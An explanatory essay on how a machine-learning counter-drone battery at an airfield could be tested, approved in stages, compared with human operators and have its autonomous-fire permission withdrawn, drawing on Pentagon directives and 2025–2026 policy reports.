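The airfield's gun and missiles are ordinary munitions, so the legal review depends mainly on whether the battery can distinguish lawful targets in the conditions the commander expects. Lawyers need test results to judge this, and results from an empty desert would not be enough for an airfield with airliners nearby. The review does little to protect the base's own military helicopters, whose safety depends on the hazard analysis.

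A learned system is harder to review if it changes after approval. Retraining the classifier to recognise a new drone may cause it to mislabel a helicopter it used to identify correctly. A full review after every change could leave the base exposed to the new drone for months, but skipping review could put an untested system on duty.

Since 2024, US guidance has set out how makers of AI medical devices can get advance approval for specified changes if they also specify how they will test them. An assessor could similarly give advance approval for retraining on new drone recordings, provided that the guard stays the same and each version passes tests on helicopter recordings that engineers have never seen. Engineers would learn from repeated tests which changes pass, so testers would have to replace some of the recordings regularly.

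In 2019, states in the CCW talks endorsed guiding principles that call for assessing and reducing risks throughout design, development, testing and deployment. The December 2025 draft limits learning during use, but the limit does not cover engineers retraining a weapon between missions. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. None of these sets a test standard, such as a maximum failure rate or a number of trials.

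### What the Pentagon requires before approval

The directive's testing rules, which also cover weapons exempt from senior review, require:

- verification that the hardware and software meet their specifications, validation that they do the intended job, and realistic testing that looks for unexpected behaviour
- evidence that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms using new data
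- tests of later changes, to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features
- extra tests of each new operating state, and possibly of the whole system if a change affects how it moves between states
- monitoring for changes in the design or surroundings that make more testing necessary

Engineers might retrain the classifier overnight after an attack by a new drone, but testers could not repeat 1,100 silent helicopter flights by morning. The airfield needs a fallback for the weeks until retesting is finished, such as sending every slow track to the operator.

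The directive does not state how much evidence is enough. Scharre (2023) notes that the earlier version required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the current one requires them to "provide sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement. The new wording is more realistic, since no finite number of trials can guarantee that a weapon will work as expected. But the assessor still has to define "sufficient" as a failure rate and a confidence level before seeing the results. Otherwise, any test record without failures can be declared sufficient afterwards.

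An approval for the airfield should state which software version, threats, hours, friendly aircraft and weather the evidence covers. It should also have an expiry date and name someone who can withdraw the approval.

### Starting with a small part of the job

The assessor could first allow the battery to fire without individual approval only at rockets, in the barrage setting. Against drones, the battery would stay in approval mode day and night, while its shadow decisions provided evidence on whether it could safely fire without approval. If the evidence was good, the next stage could extend this permission to drones in sectors that no helicopter route crosses.

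Each stage needs a minimum amount of evidence as well as a minimum duration. Three months without drones provide no evidence of how the battery handles drones, although they may provide plenty about how it handles helicopters.

Interim approvals under the Pentagon's September 2026 counter-drone memo could support this gradual approach. The memo also requires approvers to use test results and safety measures that another service has already accepted, according to ExecutiveGov. Reuse saves time when two bases have the same gun, software and traffic. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* says the bar on repeating a safety review is limited to the same system, configuration and use case. Retraining a classifier arguably creates a new configuration, as does moving the system to a base with helicopters when the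 original tests had none.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

There is too little public evidence to judge how safely defensive weapons that use machine learning could fire on their own. The Navy's account of its machine-learning radar filter gives no error rates, and the X-62A flights did not test whether software could identify an unknown aircraft. Manufacturers tend to announce successful interceptions, which do not show how many friendly aircraft a system would have fired on.

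Independent testing has also lost capacity. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent testing office, to shrink by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said the cut would remove duplication and speed up fielding. Under the directive, the office sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and decides what data to collect after fielding. A smaller staff must do this work as the number of AI projects grows.

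In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that helps staff apply the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions. Although the sample is small, includes early-stage projects and covers surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, the findings are a bad sign for any approval that relies on monitoring to catch problems the tests missed.

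Counter-drone policy puts pressure on those who refuse or delay approval. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that approvers must treat delay as an operational risk. The counter-drone task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures, which could help assessors learn from one another's near misses. Under a corrected memo dated 5 November, officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026). An assessor who asks for another 55 days of silent flights would have to justify the delay. An assessor who approves the battery should have to sign an equally detailed account of the risk to friendly aircraft.

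The Pentagon's wider programme for autonomous weapons, Project Agincourt, will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders as saying that systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Combat is a poor way to measure rare mistakes, although it is the most realistic test available. If a battery destroys 50 drones and hits none of the ten friendly aircraft that fly past it, ten is too few to show how often it would hit one by mistake.

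Rules on software records are more useful to an assessor. Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required human review of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* explains. Teams that use AI to write or test software must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. If engineers used an AI coding tool to write the airfield's guard, a person would have to check the code, and the assessor could use the records to find out whether the same tool had written the tests.

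The proposed reliability standards do not set an acceptable failure rate. Military Standard 882E gives only example probabilities. UL 4600, a civilian standard for autonomous products, requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe. This approach suits the airfield because an assessor can combine trials with physical limits such as no-fire sectors. But a persuasive argument can rest on a false assumption, such as that the radios are independent of each other, so someone outside the project should try to refute the argument.

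### Does the battery have to beat its operators?

One view is that a weapon should be allowed to fire on its own once it makes no more mistakes than people do, because people would die during the wait for a perfect one. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made a similar argument about driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In their model, introducing cars slightly safer than the average driver usually saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones, partly because the cars improved with use.

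The same argument also applies to rockets, which would get through if the battery waited for a human decision. The battery should instead have to perform better than the older rules based on speed and trajectory, which don't need a learned classifier.

For drones, the battery operating alone is compared with the battery and its operator working together. If the classifier mislabels one helicopter in 1,000 as a drone and a careful operator wrongly approves firing on one in 20 of those, together they would fire on one helicopter in 20,000. To match this without the operator, the other safeguards must prevent firing on at least 19 of every 20 mislabelled helicopters. Testers could replay mislabelled tracks through those safeguards. If the safeguards prevented firing in all of 60 replays, testers could be 95 per cent confident that no more than one in 20 mislabelled helicopters would get through.

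The battery should have to beat the average combined performance by a clear margin, not just match it, and do no worse in any important group of cases, such as helicopters at night. The margin is needed because an operator's lapse usually affects one battery, while a flaw in the classifier affects every battery that uses the same version, perhaps on the same night. An enemy who finds the flaw can also exploit it repeatedly. While testers collect the evidence, the operator will continue to refuse to engage some real attackers. This is usually acceptable when the operator has 50 seconds to check a single drone, but it may not be during a mass attack.

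### When to withdraw approval

The battery should lose permission to fire at drones on its own when the conditions on which that permission was based no longer hold. It can return to approval mode immediately while the assessor investigates, and keep its separate permission for rockets if the problem does not affect them.

The clearest reason to retest the system is a new type of aircraft. If the enemy starts using jet-powered drones, or the base receives a new model of helicopter, the old error rates do not apply to them. The old rates also stop applying after retraining, even if the engineers report higher overall accuracy, because the system may have become better at identifying drones but worse at identifying helicopters. The fingerprint check at start-up should therefore block pre-authorised mode until the assessor has approved the new version.

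A rising override rate is another warning sign. Suppose operators refused four of 200 recommendations during the trials and 12 of the next 200. If the underlying refusal rate were still 2%, 12 or more refusals would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 sets of 200. Either the classifier is getting worse, the traffic has changed, or a new crew is applying different standards. In pre-authorised mode, these counts have to come from the tracks that the battery still refers to the crew and from recordings of the rest.

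Near misses give earlier warning than accidents. If the classifier labels a helicopter as a drone and the guard blocks the shot, no accident is recorded. The system was approved on the assumption that one such mislabelling would occur every 50 days. At that rate, three would occur within ten days by chance in only about one in 900 ten-day periods. If three do occur, the commander should withdraw permission that day rather than wait for the guard to fail to block a shot.
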